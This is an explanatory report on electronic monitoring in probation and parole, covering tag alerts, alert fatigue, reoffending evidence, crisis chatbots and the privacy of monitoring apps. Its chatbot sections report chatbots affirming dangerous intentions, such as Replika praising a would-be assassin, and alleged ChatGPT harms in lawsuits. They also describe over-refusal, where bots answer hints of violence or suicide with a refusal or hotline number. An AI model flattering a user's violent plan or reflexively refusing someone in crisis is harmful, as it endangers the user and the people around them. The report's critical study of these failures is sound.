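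Some alerts are never sent because the person has no working tag. The inspectors found that 55% of GPS and curfew tags were fitted in good time, and that some took up to five months. In March 2026 the prison and probation service was checking the cases of about 8,900 people with an active order but no recorded tag, around 24% of everyone who should have had one. Some of these were outdated records of orders that had ended, but the service couldn't yet say how many.

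### Evan Ebel and the tags in Wisconsin

On 14 March 2013, the ankle tag worn by Evan Ebel, a parolee in Colorado, sent a tampering alert. Officers searched his home and concluded that he had fled only on 19 March, according to parole records that the state later released. By then he had killed Nathan Leon, who delivered pizzas, and that evening he killed Tom Clements, the head of Colorado's prison system, at Clements's front door. The warrant for Ebel's arrest came the next day. He died after a shootout with police in Texas on 21 March.

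The tag worked, although people often describe this case as a failure of electronic monitoring. The alert arrived three days before the first murder, but the response was delayed. The flat might still have been empty if someone had visited on 14 March, but the visit would probably have led to a warrant sooner. Any police officer who stopped him would then have had grounds to hold him.

Custody after a false alert is harder to document, because the agency that made the mistake usually holds the records. In 2013 the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism interviewed people on GPS tags who described going to jail after the equipment lost their signal, although they had broken no rule. These are the wearers' own accounts, but they are plausible, because the signal had disappeared and staff in an office can't tell whether a wearer is in a concrete basement or has wrapped the tag in foil.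 Pandian cites the Vera Institute, an American group that campaigns against mass incarceration, which similarly warns that malfunctions in supervision apps can lead to re-arrest. Neither source gives a rate, and one can't be calculated for England and Wales while most breach packs have no recorded outcome.

### Why officers stop reading alerts

Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many false or trivial alerts that they respond slowly, carelessly or not at all, and this takes fewer alerts than one might think.

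If a detector wrongly fires on 2% of person-days, an officer with 60 cases will get 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 false alerts a day. With three such detectors, for location, alcohol and missed check-ins, the officer will get 3.6. If each takes 15 minutes to look up, call about and record, the officer will spend 54 minutes a day on false alerts.

This assumes that officers work every day. If nobody covers the weekend, an officer arrives on Monday to three days of alerts, about 11 in total, and needs 2 hours and 42 minutes to clear the false ones. An alert about something dangerous on Saturday night would go unread until Monday, mixed in with the false ones. The Public Accounts Committee's *Probation services pushed to the brink of collapse in England and Wales* cites an estimate that officers there have worked at 118% of capacity for several years. They have no spare time to clear alerts, so they will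 have to take it from appointments or from the checks themselves.

An officer who spends two minutes on each alert instead of 15 cuts the daily total to about seven minutes. This is reasonable for the officer, since nearly every alert turns out to be nothing. But in two minutes the officer can only glance at a map, not phone the person, which makes it harder to recognise the rare alert that matters. To fix this, managers have to reduce the number of alerts rather than tell staff to be more vigilant.

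### Ways to cut the load

One flat battery can produce a low-battery alert, a lost location and a missed check-in. Grouping these into one report saves the most time when the false alerts share a cause. If all three detectors in the example always fired together, the officer would get 1.2 reports a day instead of 3.6 alerts and spend 18 minutes a day on them. But the officer could miss a separate event in the group, such as a cut strap listed under a battery fault. Grouping can also add up lapses that are trivial on their own. The prison and probation service is reviewing an "accumulated time violation" policy for court bail, which, as the name suggests, totals short absences.

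Ranking keeps every alert in the queue but changes the order in which the officer reads them. CJTEC describes dashboards that highlight people who have missed a check-in or a drug test. A better ranking would score each alert by multiplying the chance that it is correct by the harm if it is. For example, an alert that someone is approaching a victim, with a 5% chance of being correct and a harm of 100 units, would score 5, while a curfew alert with a 50% chance and a harm of 2 would score 1. The National Audit Office recommended that the prison service consider a broadly similar risk-based approach. But a busy officer may never reach the alerts at the bottom of the list. And if the ranking uses a person's general risk score, any bias in that score will also affect whose alerts get attention.

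A short delay before sending an alert can filter out stray location readings. If a tag reports once a minute and 1% of its readings wrongly put the wearer inside a forbidden zone, it produces about 14 false readings a day. Requiring two in a row would reduce this to about one false alert a week if the errors were independent, and would delay real alerts by one minute. But errors cluster, because the wearer is often still near the tall building that caused the first one, so the reduction will be smaller. Waiting 15 minutes would filter out more false readings, but that is too long when the zone surrounds a victim's home.

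The system can also send the supervised person a question before it alerts an officer. The prison and probation service has been developing "e-surveillance", which would notify wearers of a breach almost immediately so that they could correct it. Officials would see the breach through a separate data tool. It was a prototype in 2026, with development on hold until June and no rollout date.

Messaging the wearer is the right first step for a low battery, since only the wearer can plug in the charger. It would also suit someone who is five minutes late for curfew. After a cut strap, however, the message would either go to a discarded tag or warn the wearer that officers might soon be looking for him. Whoever sets up the system also has to decide how it treats a missing reply. If that counts as another violation, someone who was asleep would have two violations instead of one.

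Agencies should handle different kinds of alert differently. A battery warning can go to the wearer first and reach an officer only if the tag goes dead. An alert that the wearer is approaching a victim should go to a person at once, without the system asking a question first, and agencies should accept many false alarms of this kind. Staff can handle those only if other alerts no longer fill the queue.

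### Whether tagging reduces reoffending

The Ministry of Justice published three impact evaluations of tagging in 2025. According to the National Audit Office's summary, curfew tags were associated with lower reoffending over 12 months, by about 8 percentage points for suspended sentences and 11 for community orders. For GPS tags, the difference was about 7 points for some crimes, such as theft and robbery. A separate analysis of curfew tags based on court reconvictions found smaller differences. The Ministry of Justice prefers to say that tags can cut reoffending by around 20%, which sounds larger because it is a relative figure. For example, a fall from 35% to 28% is a drop of 7 percentage points but a relative drop of 20%.

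Other results are weaker. An interim evaluation of alcohol tags for people on licence found no statistically significant effect on recall to prison. Foster and Youle found that tagging domestic abusers did not significantly change the rate of domestic violence incidents while they were tagged. They call their analysis experimental, and it used police intelligence reports, which miss emotional abuse and coercive control. The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026), notes from a 2024 expert meeting, says the evidence on monitoring technology is mixed and depends heavily on context.

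Foster and Youle used propensity score matching rather than randomised trials. This method estimates each person's chance of being tagged from their recorded characteristics, then compares tagged and untagged people with similar chances. It can't correct for unrecorded differences. For instance, officials may decide against tagging someone who is homeless because a tag needs to be charged. If the data don't capture how settled a person's housing is, the estimated effect of tags will include the effects of a stable home.

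A 2013 study in Argentina by the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky had a stronger design. Courts assigned detainees to judges at random, and some judges favoured tags far more than others. People released from tagging reoffended much less than similar people released from prison, but this may be mainly because prison makes people more likely to reoffend.

None of this isolates the effect of alerts. A tagged man stays in at night, knows that the police can check where he was, and has an excuse when his old friends call. Any of these could change his behaviour even if police ignored every alert. In the ministry's scheme for burglars and thieves, police compare tag locations with recorded crimes afterwards. The National Audit Office reports that this let police rule out suspects, resulting in an estimated 16,000 fewer arrests, which did not require live alerts.

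The disappointing result for domestic abusers is equally weak evidence about fast alerts, because the scheme seldom had them. Its evaluation covered orders that ended by February 2025. From August 2024 to July 2025, Serco sent fewer than half of its breach notifications on time in most months, measured against the time limits that applied later. A proper test of fast alerts would give everyone the same tags and conditions, but randomly assign whether an officer received a person's alerts immediately or in a log the next morning. It would have to exclude cases where a known victim was in danger, but it could include alerts about curfews, batteries and most alcohol readings.

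### Faster help and more violations

The main argument for alerts is that they cover the hours when no officer is watching. If a man enters a forbidden street at 11 pm, only a machine will detect it, and without one the victim has to notice him herself. The Ministry of Justice also points out that 83% of probation staff in a survey said its domestic abuse tags gave victims peace of mind. But that figure reflects what staff believe, and peace of mind is good for a victim only if the tags actually protect her.

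Pia Sinha of the Prison Reform Trust, quoted by the legal news site The Justice Gap, warned that routine tagging could lead to more breaches and recalls and so put more pressure on prisons. The ministry's own forecast partly supports her warning. According to the National Audit Office, the ministry expects police to deal with about 4,200 more bail breaches a year that end in custody, partly because of wider tagging. Some of those people will have been dangerous, but others will have committed breaches that often go undetected when people on bail aren't tagged.

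In the same article, Claire Waxman, the Victims' Commissioner, made a different objection, that tags give victims a false sense of security unless enforcement follows quickly. This is the more serious problem, because it undermines the main reason for having alerts. A system that takes a day to deliver an alert still records the violation, which can send the supervised person back to prison, but the victim gets no help that night. She may even be less safe than before if she stays in a flat she would have left had she known nobody was coming.

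## Chatbots that try to calm a crisis

An official has to act on an alert, but a chatbot could message a person on probation or parole within seconds when he is somewhere he shouldn't be, and he can end the danger by leaving. The National Institute of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Development to Support Community Supervision* (2019), the call for proposals that led to the Georgia and Purdue projects, lists actions software might take by itself when location data suggest trouble, such as alerting the officer or a mentor, suggesting a cooling-off period somewhere safe, or starting a chatbot "trained to deescalate situations".

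The call doesn't describe the conversation, but there is published guidance on calming people. *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient* (2012), a guide for emergency psychiatry by Richmond and colleagues, tells staff to use short sentences, find out what the person wants, set clear limits and offer choices. A chatbot could attempt all of that, but it can't follow the advice on distance and posture or see whether the person is calming down. The evidence for de-escalation itself is also limited. A 2017 Cochrane review of de-escalation for people whose psychosis had made them aggressive or agitated found no randomised trials that met its criteria.

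### An invented conversation

Take the man from the earlier example again. He has been drinking, and his phone is one street away from his former partner's flat.

If he opens the chat himself, he at least wants to talk, but a chat opened by a trigger may interrupt someone who is fine. With the looser threshold in the earlier invented example, that would be true of 96% of triggered chats. The bot also has to explain why it is writing, and the honest explanation is that his pulse is high and he is near a place he must avoid.

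Suppose the bot just asks if he is okay, and he types "fine. who is this". A scripted bot, which sends stored messages according to fixed rules, may accept "fine" and close the chat. A language model will probably keep him talking, but it might also tell him that the chat is private when the agency hasn't promised that.

The bot then needs to ask plainly whether he is thinking of hurting himself or anyone else, and whether he has a weapon. He answers, "hes in there with her. wont be smiling tomorrow". A script that searches for words like "kill" and "knife" finds nothing and sends its next question. A language model is more likely to recognize the threat. But if its developers trained it to respond to any hint of violence with a refusal and a hotline number, he will probably put the phone away.

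By now a human should be on the way, and the bot has to keep him typing until help arrives. It sends one short message at a time to slow things down. It also suggests what he may be feeling, saying that he sounds angry, maybe humiliated, and leaves him room to correct it. A scripted bot can name only the emotions its writers thought of, and a message that he "seems stressed" may irritate a furious man. A language model may instead send three sympathetic paragraphs at once, or agree that he has every right to be furious with her. In *Sympathy for the Robots*, a 2026 essay on AI, clinicians and justice, Adler warns that such models tend to affirm what users tell them, even when it is dangerous.

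Next the bot suggests that he leave or call someone, ideally by offering two easy options, such as walking to the main road or phoning his brother. A scripted bot may suggest his brother even though the brother moved away last year, and a language model may suggest something that breaks his conditions, such as phoning his former partner to talk it through. Developers can put his conditions in the model's instructions, but they would also need separate software to check each suggestion, because a model doesn't always follow its instructions.

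The bot then reassesses by asking where he is and whether his anger has eased, and he types "walking home. calm". Either kind of bot will accept his answer unless it has his location. If it does, and he hasn't moved, it must either ignore the lie or confront him and sound like his officer. The chat should close only if he is safe, and otherwise a human should take over. If he stops replying, neither kind of bot can tell whether he may have fallen asleep or reached her door.

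The safest design would probably combine the two, using a language model to interpret what he types and fixed rules to decide when to call a human. People could write and approve the messages about danger beforehand. The chatbot would be somewhat less fluent, and it would still miss things. Adler points out that good practitioners often abandon the script because of something the person has just disclosed, and that they rarely write down how they knew to do it.

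### What Purdue built

The Purdue-led project received $1,999,778 and ran until December 2023. The National Institute of Justice had expected deployable technology that year.

The planned trial would randomly assign half of its 250 participants to the system and half to a control group. According to Green and Rigano, participants would have left confinement in the previous 30 days and have a moderate to high risk of reoffending. Even at this stage, the plan was more modest than the agency's vision. According to Purdue University's *Artificial intelligence examines best ways to keep parolees from recommitting crimes* (2020), the AI would examine the data at intervals, not in real time, so it could find patterns in past crises but couldn't interrupt one as it happened.

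*AI Enabled Community Supervision for Criminal Justice Services* (Rogers, 2024) describes the system the team delivered, the Support and Monitoring System for Community Supervision (SMS4CS), which linked an Android phone and a smartwatch to a web dashboard. The phone app gave people points and set them tasks from the 5-Key Model, a reentry programme that covers healthy thinking, work, coping, relationships and social life. It also warned users who approached a forbidden area. A health app recorded heart rate and asked people to rate their stress as none, low, medium or high. Rogers writes that the system could alert emergency services when someone was in acute stress or danger, but describes no case in which it did.

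The chatbot took people through lessons and assessments. It displayed a stored statement, asked a stored question, saved whatever the person typed and went on to the next item. Rogers calls it interactive but "not intelligent", and acknowledges that it would save an irrelevant answer and carry on. It would also have saved a message from someone about to hurt his brother and gone on to the next item.

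The team also developed an AI version, which checked whether an answer fitted the question and, if it didn't, generated a request for the person to correct it. This version remained a separate research product outside SMS4CS. Its purpose was to collect usable answers, not to de-escalate, and it might well have treated a threat sent during a lesson about work as an off-topic reply.

Thirty-five people tested the system over about four months. Rogers reports that every enrolment and device setup succeeded, that nobody asked the help desk for technical assistance and that the system "worked essentially flawlessly", although the team fixed about 20 bugs. Average engagement was 22 minutes, but Rogers doesn't specify whether that means per day, per visit or in total, so the figure could indicate impressive engagement or almost none.

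The test could not show whether SMS4CS helped anyone. The study protocol prevented the team from analysing effects on reentry or recidivism. It also restricted the dashboard to researchers acting as case managers, so the county's own case managers, who typically have caseloads of 50 to 60 people, could not say whether it saved them work. The National Institute of Justice had asked applicants to measure outcomes such as rearrest, housing and employment, and to archive their data. Rogers says the project focused on technology and created no datasets, though the team published its code.

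The original trial might have produced little clear evidence. With 125 people in each group and a rearrest rate of 40% among the controls, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the system cut rearrests to about 24%. Few criminal justice programmes achieve a reduction that large. A positive result would also not have shown which part of the package (points, meetings, warnings or chat) had worked.

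### Other justice chatbots

Most chatbots in probation and parole give information or check on people. A Louisiana probation department set one up in three weeks during the pandemic, when it was struggling to follow up with more than 500 people on probation for substance abuse. According to CJTTEC's *Chatbots in the Criminal Justice System*, an overview from a US technology testing centre, the chatbot texted each person weekly to ask "Are you ok?" If someone answered no, it sent them a phone number to call and notified their officer, but did not try to calm them itself.

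Ohio's planned bot was more ambitious. The University of Cincinnati's *UC-developed chatbot to help supervision officers, parolees* describes the plan as it stood in 2023. The bot would give people curated information, motivate them, and screen them for needs and risky behaviour. If someone was suicidal, it would alert a centre staffed around the clock and try to help in the meantime, the feature closest to de-escalation. The developers used videos of how officers should respond in different scenarios. They also wanted the bot to detect deception, which is hard to reconcile with their hope that it would be "like their friend".

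In the UK, SherlockAI directs people leaving prison to services such as housing and benefits, and encourages lawful choices. Nicholson and Codd, in *SherlockAI and the Sentencing Review*, call it an evidence-based tool with great potential, but both are directors of the organisation behind it, and they give no outcome data. The government-commissioned Independent Sentencing Review thought it deserved further evaluation.

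PARCA, an American app, turns case plans into daily goals. Q2i's *PARCA Brings Agentic AI to Community Corrections* (2025) says the app sends guidance, reminders, incentives and alerts. Travis County, Texas, uses it with people on probation for domestic violence, according to EIN Presswire's *Travis County Deploys AI-Enabled PARCA Platform* (2026). This company press release offers only "early observations" of better attendance. BiotechHunter's *PARCA (a Digital Tool) to Improve Justice and Health* reproduces a trial registration that lists 50 participants in two Texas counties and a completion date of May 2027.

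| System | Main function | Status | Attempts de-escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS4CS | Scripted lessons and assessments | Piloted with 35 people | No |
| Louisiana text bot | Weekly check-in | Used during the pandemic | No, but it gives a number and notifies the officer |
| Ohio bot | Information and screening | Planned in 2023 | In part, while alerting a 24-hour centre |
| SherlockAI | Guidance to services | Built, no published outcomes | No |
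| PARCA | Goals, reminders and rewards | In use, with a trial under way | Not among its advertised functions |

No published trial appears to have tested a crisis de-escalation chatbot with people on probation or parole, so the case for using one depends on evidence from mental health care.

### What mental health chatbots can do

In the best-known trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a language model they had trained on therapy dialogues, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of the adults Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved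 more with Therabot.

That is a large difference for four weeks, though a waiting list is an easy comparison because the people on it know they are getting no treatment. Staff also monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety, for example because of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written, such as medical advice. That is roughly one intervention for every four users, in a trial that excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic.

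Tests of how chatbots respond to danger gave worse results. Adler describes a 2025 Stanford study in which popular therapy chatbots failed to challenge delusions and missed clear signs of suicidal thinking. In one scenario, a person who had just lost their job asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and a therapy bot answered with the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers. The facts were correct, but a human helper would have asked why the person wanted to know.

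*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) reports how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini responded to 30 questions about suicide, each put to every chatbot 100 times. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. No chatbot directly answered any question in the highest risk category. In the category just below it, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini looks the most cautious on this measure, but a chatbot can also fail someone by refusing to discuss suicide at all.

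Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so these figures shouldn't be taken as describing current ones. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI ran these tests itself and deliberately chose hard cases, so failure rates in ordinary use should be lower. But a probation agency might buy a cheaper or older model, so it would need to test the exact version it planned to use, including on threats against other people, which neither academic study covered.

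### Documented harms

In the closest documented case to a supervision crisis, heard in an English court, a chatbot praised a user who had confided a violent plan. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion on the app Replika. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Chail was psychotic at the time and had planned an attack for his own reasons, so the bot may not have caused it.

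Several American lawsuits make stronger claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16 in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself that August, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions about her. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death, but it had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, such as a person in crisis might have at night.

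A scripted bot can also become unsafe when its vendor changes it. The US National Eating Disorders Association offered a bot called Tessa, which researchers had designed to give pre-written advice. The vendor then added generative AI to its system. In 2023 users reported that Tessa was recommending calorie counting and weight loss, and the association took it down. Unless its contract forbids such changes, a probation agency could approve a script line by line and later find that an update lets the bot say things the agency never approved.

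### Angry, drunk or under orders

Therabot's users were seeking help for symptoms that had lasted weeks or months, and the trial measured whether those symptoms eased. It did not measure whether the chatbot could change what someone does in the next ten minutes, which is what matters when a man is standing outside his former partner's flat. People on probation also more often have the problems that kept volunteers out of such studies. The Ministry of Justice's *NHS and probation join forces to break cycle of reoffending* says they are far more likely than the general public to have mental health and addiction problems. The ministry's response is to put clinicians in probation offices in four pilot areas to screen up to 4,000 people.

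Anger changes the effect of a sympathetic reply. Someone who feels worthless may benefit from hearing that their feelings make sense, but a jealous man may take the same words as confirmation that his partner deserves to be hurt. Adler cites research finding that more empathy from a therapist helps up to a point, then levels off or even does harm, and that reading the client accurately matters more than the amount of warmth. An accurate reading is hard when a chatbot has only a few misspelt words to go on.

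Alcohol makes de-escalation even harder. A drunk person may lose track of the conversation after two messages and forget a promise within minutes. A crisis worker on the phone can hear slurred speech, a second voice or a door slamming. A text bot can't hear any of this, though a breath tester might show it that the person has been drinking.

Requiring people to use a chatbot creates a different problem. Therabot's volunteers could stop at any time, so their continued use suggests that they found it worthwhile. People whose licence conditions require them to answer may type whatever ends the conversation fastest, and the agency's dashboard would record a successful de-escalation. Adler thinks it is easy to imagine a court ordering AI-based treatment. If that happened, a completed conversation would be at least as much a sign of obedience as of calm.

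Some distress also has a cause that talking won't remove. Adler argues that chatbots tend to treat panic or despair as a symptom inside the person, who may have lost their benefits or be sleeping in a car. A breathing exercise does little for a man who has nowhere to go after his hostel locks its doors at 11 pm. The bot would need to ask about housing early and be able to direct him to a place that will take him.

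### Does it help to keep the officer involved?

The Government Office for Science is more hopeful. Its October 2026 note says there is "good evidence" that chatbots and apps which encourage self-responsibility or help with addiction add value when they support the relationship between staff and offenders instead of replacing it. The condition is sensible, but the evidence is weaker than "good" suggests.

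One of the note's sources, Camello and others (2021), appears to be the CJTTEC overview. It reports how many people use various chatbots and what the chatbots are for, but it isn't a trial and doesn't compare a bot that supports an officer with one that replaces the officer. Another source, a 2017 study by McDougall and colleagues, evaluated self-service kiosks that people in prison use to order meals and manage their own affairs. It found encouraging results on behaviour and reoffending, but the kiosks don't hold conversations, and the study took place in prisons rather than in probation.

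To test the claim properly, researchers would have to give two groups the same chatbot and vary only the officer's involvement. No such comparison seems to exist. The narrower point that relationships with officers matter to people under supervision has better support. Nacro's *The Better Futures Project* (2026) interviewed 74 people who had been on probation and received the charity's help. It warns that lasting change can suffer when managing risk takes precedence over rehabilitation. These are the views of one charity's clients, and they concern officers, not software. But a chatbot that both comforts people and reports them would create the same conflict.

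A chatbot can replace a relationship without anyone intending it. The Ohio developers said their chatbot would not replace meetings with officers, but their lead researcher also suggested that clients who didn't want to meet their officer could go to the chatbot. Adler cites a 2026 poll in which 58% of people who had asked AI about their mental health did not follow up with a human provider, and concludes that AI is working as a replacement. Some of them may not have needed anyone else, so the poll is weaker evidence than Adler suggests. Still, it suggests that follow-up can't be left to the user.

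The note's condition is especially hard for a crisis bot to meet, because the reason for using one at 11 pm is that the officer is at home. The bot could still support the relationship if the officer phoned the next day to ask how the night had gone, but only if the call didn't begin with an accusation.

### Laws on therapy by chatbot

Several American states passed laws in 2025 that could affect such a bot, though legislators wrote them with consumer apps in mind.

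Illinois went furthest with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which has been in force since August 2025. It bars companies and other entities from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals can use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. Fines reach $10,000 per violation. Nevada's July 2025 law bars AI providers from offering systems that provide mental health care or claiming that their systems can.

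A de-escalation bot estimates a person's emotional state and offers reassurance, which is much of what Illinois has restricted. An agency could argue that it supervises people rather than treating them, and that its clients aren't "the public". It is uncertain whether a court would agree. If it did, the state would protect people who chose a therapy app but not people whom a judge had ordered to use one, which would be strange.

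Other states allow these conversations but regulate them. Since May 2025, Utah has required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and has limited what their suppliers can do with users' data. New York (since November 2025) and California (since January 2026) require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. A bot that was "like their friend" might count as a companion under the New York and California laws. But those laws focus on suicide and self-harm, so an agency could comply with them and still have no plan for a man who threatens his former partner.

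Britain has no equivalent ban. If a maker intends its software to treat a mental health condition, the software can count as a medical device and must then meet safety requirements. A supplier may avoid these requirements by describing its product as coaching.

### Handing over at 2 a.m.

All of these designs eventually need a human, and the simplest way to provide one is to show a crisis number. In the United States people can call or text 988 at any hour, and in the UK they can ring Samaritans on 116 123. These services are good at listening, but their staff don't know the man's supervision conditions or where his former partner lives, and he has to make the call himself when he least wants to.

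A safer handover keeps the chat open while a trained worker joins it. The bot should first tell him who is coming and whether they work for probation. It should give the worker his exact words about the threat and the conditions that limit where he can go, so he doesn't have to start again. If nobody has joined within, say, two minutes, the software should call a second worker and tell him there is a delay. If he stops replying, somebody should ring him.

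When someone under supervision threatens a particular person, the worker can't wait for the conversation to go well. The worker needs the authority to send police and warn the person threatened while the bot or a colleague keeps him talking. The agency must also have decided beforehand whether to report his presence on a street he is barred from to his officer as a violation. He may ask about this, and a worker who improvises may tell him something that turns out to be false.

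This takes more staff than people might expect of a chatbot. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is about four and a half full-time jobs, or nearer six after allowing for holidays and sickness. In the earlier invented case, the looser threshold started 21 conversations a day among 1,000 people. If a third of these, or seven a day, each needed a worker for 45 minutes, a single worker would be busy for 22% of the day, and about one in five people handed over would have to wait. A second worker on duty would cut that to about one in 50. But if all seven handovers came between 8 pm and 2 am, a single worker would be busy for nearly 90% of that time, and the waits could be very long.

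At Georgia's caseload of 110 people per officer, about nine officers supervise 1,000 people, so adding six more staff to cover a single post would be a big increase. Agencies could share a centre to spread the cost. England and Wales already have Serco's 24-hour monitoring centre, but its staff review tag alerts and would need different training and powers to take a call like this one.

Adler objects that people often turn to AI because they can't reach human help, so a blanket demand for human oversight could remove the technology where human help is scarcest. That argument has some force for a chatbot that someone opens by choice to talk through a bad day, but much less for one that an agency starts on a person's phone because it believes he may be about to hurt somebody. An agency that can't provide overnight staff could still use something like Louisiana's weekly text, provided that someone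 reads the answers.

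## Personal phones, consent and what a chatbot passes on

A chatbot that checks on people is of little use unless somebody reads their answers, but the people typing rarely know who will read them. A man on probation might type "I am going to hurt him" into a supervision app on his own phone, and may think he is just venting to a machine. By the next morning, the app's vendor, his officer and a detective could all have a copy.

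### The route of one message

Anyone who can unlock the phone can read the message. That may include the person's partner and, in the United States, often their officer, because many people accept warrantless searches as a condition of supervision. The app then encrypts the message and sends it to the vendor. Whoever runs the Wi-Fi can't read it, but may still learn that someone nearby is under supervision if the app contacts a server whose name could identify the product. *Electronic Monitoring Smartphone Apps*, a 2022 study by Owens, Alem and colleagues, found that six of 16 apps contacted such servers.

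The vendor's server decrypts the messages a person sends to the chatbot, so staff with the right access can read them. If the chatbot runs on another company's language model, that company usually receives the messages too. Depending on the contract, the officer may see the whole chat, a summary or just an alert. The officer can pass this to the police, and a prosecutor can demand it from the agency or the vendor.

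| Where the message is | Who can read it | How long it may stay | Who else it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Anyone who can unlock or search it | Until he deletes it, or longer in a backup | Everyone in his other messages and photos |
| Network | Nobody, if the app encrypts it properly | The vendor's name may stay in network logs | Housemates who share the connection |
| Vendor and model supplier | Authorised staff, including reviewers of flagged chats | Often unstated | The man he is angry with |
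| Agency | His officer and colleagues with access | Usually as long as the case file | Relatives and friends he mentions |
| Police and courts | Investigators, lawyers and possibly the public | Possibly for good | Anyone the evidence names |

Vendors seldom commit to a deletion date. Of the nine relevant privacy policies that Owens and colleagues found, only ShadowTrack's gave a fixed period, and it let the company keep face recognition data for up to seven years after a person left the programme. By contrast, Purdue's trial system regularly wiped location and heart-rate logs after using them, according to Rogers, because keeping them would be a privacy risk. It permanently kept records of meetings, including why someone had missed one. Rogers considers those records harmless, but in real supervision a missed meeting can be a technical violation.

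A user who deletes a chat can't be sure it is gone, because a court can order the company to keep it. TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* cites the New York Times's copyright case, in which a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over more than 20 million ChatGPT logs.

Some suppliers also report users to the police on their own initiative. TechRadar describes a Florida woman who faced charges in October 2026 after Anthropic's software flagged her chats with its Claude chatbot, staff reviewed them and the company contacted the police. The Bulgarian newspaper Sega, in *Разговорите с ChatGPT могат да стигнат до съда*, relays a similar case from a Washington Post review. OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had described plans to hurt his former girlfriend, and a court later convicted him. Such reports are probably rare, given how many people use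 these products. The review found only 12 public court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs, though the real number is probably higher. Police often find the chats on a suspect's phone after the suspect agrees to a search.

The message also contains information about "him", and he has not consented. Removing his name may not protect him because other details can still identify a person, as a lawyer quoted by TechRadar points out.

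### Inside sixteen monitoring apps

Owens and colleagues studied 16 Android apps that American agencies used for probation, parole, pretrial release and immigration cases. They downloaded the apps by August 2021, so their findings describe old versions. They read each app's code to see which data it could request and what outside software it contained, then ran the app for ten minutes and recorded its internet traffic. They did not get past the login screen, partly because officers create most of the accounts, so the recordings show only the minimum that the apps send and include no check-ins.

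Fifteen apps requested precise location, 13 the camera and 12 the microphone. Two requested the contact list. Fourteen contained at least one tracker, which is software that collects data about a user or how they use an app. Most of the trackers came from Google and served purposes such as usage statistics and crash reports. But an app called Sprokit sent data to Facebook every five minutes, including motion-sensor readings, despite the promise of "no tracking" on its website. It had at most 500 downloads.

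At the other extreme, Uptrust requested none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. Its website listed 104 state and local agencies that had used it. An agency can therefore do some supervision by phone without access to location, camera or microphone. A curfew app needs location, but an agency could ask every vendor to justify any permission that Uptrust does not request.

Only nine apps had a privacy policy that covered the app itself. Eight of those policies allowed the company to share data with police, courts or supervisors, and seven mentioned marketing. One vendor told users to send deletion requests to their supervising authority, so they would have to ask their own officers to erase evidence about them.

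Owens and colleagues also read all 257 public reviews of the apps, of which 165 were negative and 75 positive. Malfunctions were the most common complaint, and 23 reviewers worried that a fault would get them a violation. People with a grievance are more likely to write a review, so these numbers don't measure how often the apps fail.

### Living with SmartLINK and ShadowTrack

Owens, Eiger and colleagues followed their code audit with an interview study, *Understanding experiences with compulsory immigration surveillance in the U.S.* (2025). They spoke to nine immigrant rights advocates about SmartLINK, an app that about 160,000 people had to use in March 2025 while the immigration authorities dealt with their cases. The researchers did not interview migrants for fear of exposing them to retaliation, so the evidence is second-hand and comes from people who mostly oppose the programme. It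 also concerns immigration rather than probation, but SmartLINK works in much the same way as probation apps, with face checks and location tracking.

One advocate's client lost three jobs because of check-ins, which can come while someone is working on an assembly line. Another client lost a place to live because undocumented housemates feared that immigration officers would come to the door. When people complained about the technology, some of the vendor's case staff threatened them with detention. In a 2016 pilot, 56% of face checks failed, according to official documents that Owens and colleagues cite. The immigration agency now claims 98.5% accuracy.

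Pandian relays accounts from two users. Keck, who used ShadowTrack, said the tracking was "like being locked up again". Maria, whom the immigration authorities monitored through SmartLINK, called it an invisible leash and said she had to check in ten times on some days. But one reviewer in the 2022 study much preferred an app to an ankle tag, and another was glad not to have to drive to the probation office.

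Phones also let courts impose conditions that no officer could enforce in person. In a case described by Owens and colleagues, a juvenile court ordered a father to take five random breath tests a day through an app. He missed 993 tests in about a year, and an appeals court held that the missed tests supported ending his parental rights.

### Own phone or agency phone

People on supervision who use their own phones pay for the data and have to keep the battery charged for both the app and their own use. Ten check-ins a day with 5 MB of video each would use 1.5 GB a month, which is a lot on a cheap prepaid plan. In reviews, users complained that the apps drained their batteries, filled their storage and froze their phones. One bought an external battery, and another said he needed a separate phone just for the app. People's own phones also hold their photos, bank details and messages, and some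 apps wouldn't let anyone log in until they had granted every permission.

An agency phone moves most of these costs to the agency and keeps the app away from his private files. Purdue gave its participants both phones and watches, and Rogers writes that the team agreed with the National Institute of Justice's ethics office not to collect browsing history. But a second phone is one more thing to charge, carry and explain at work. If the agency phone is his only phone, he will use it for everything, and the agency could gain access to more of his life than before.

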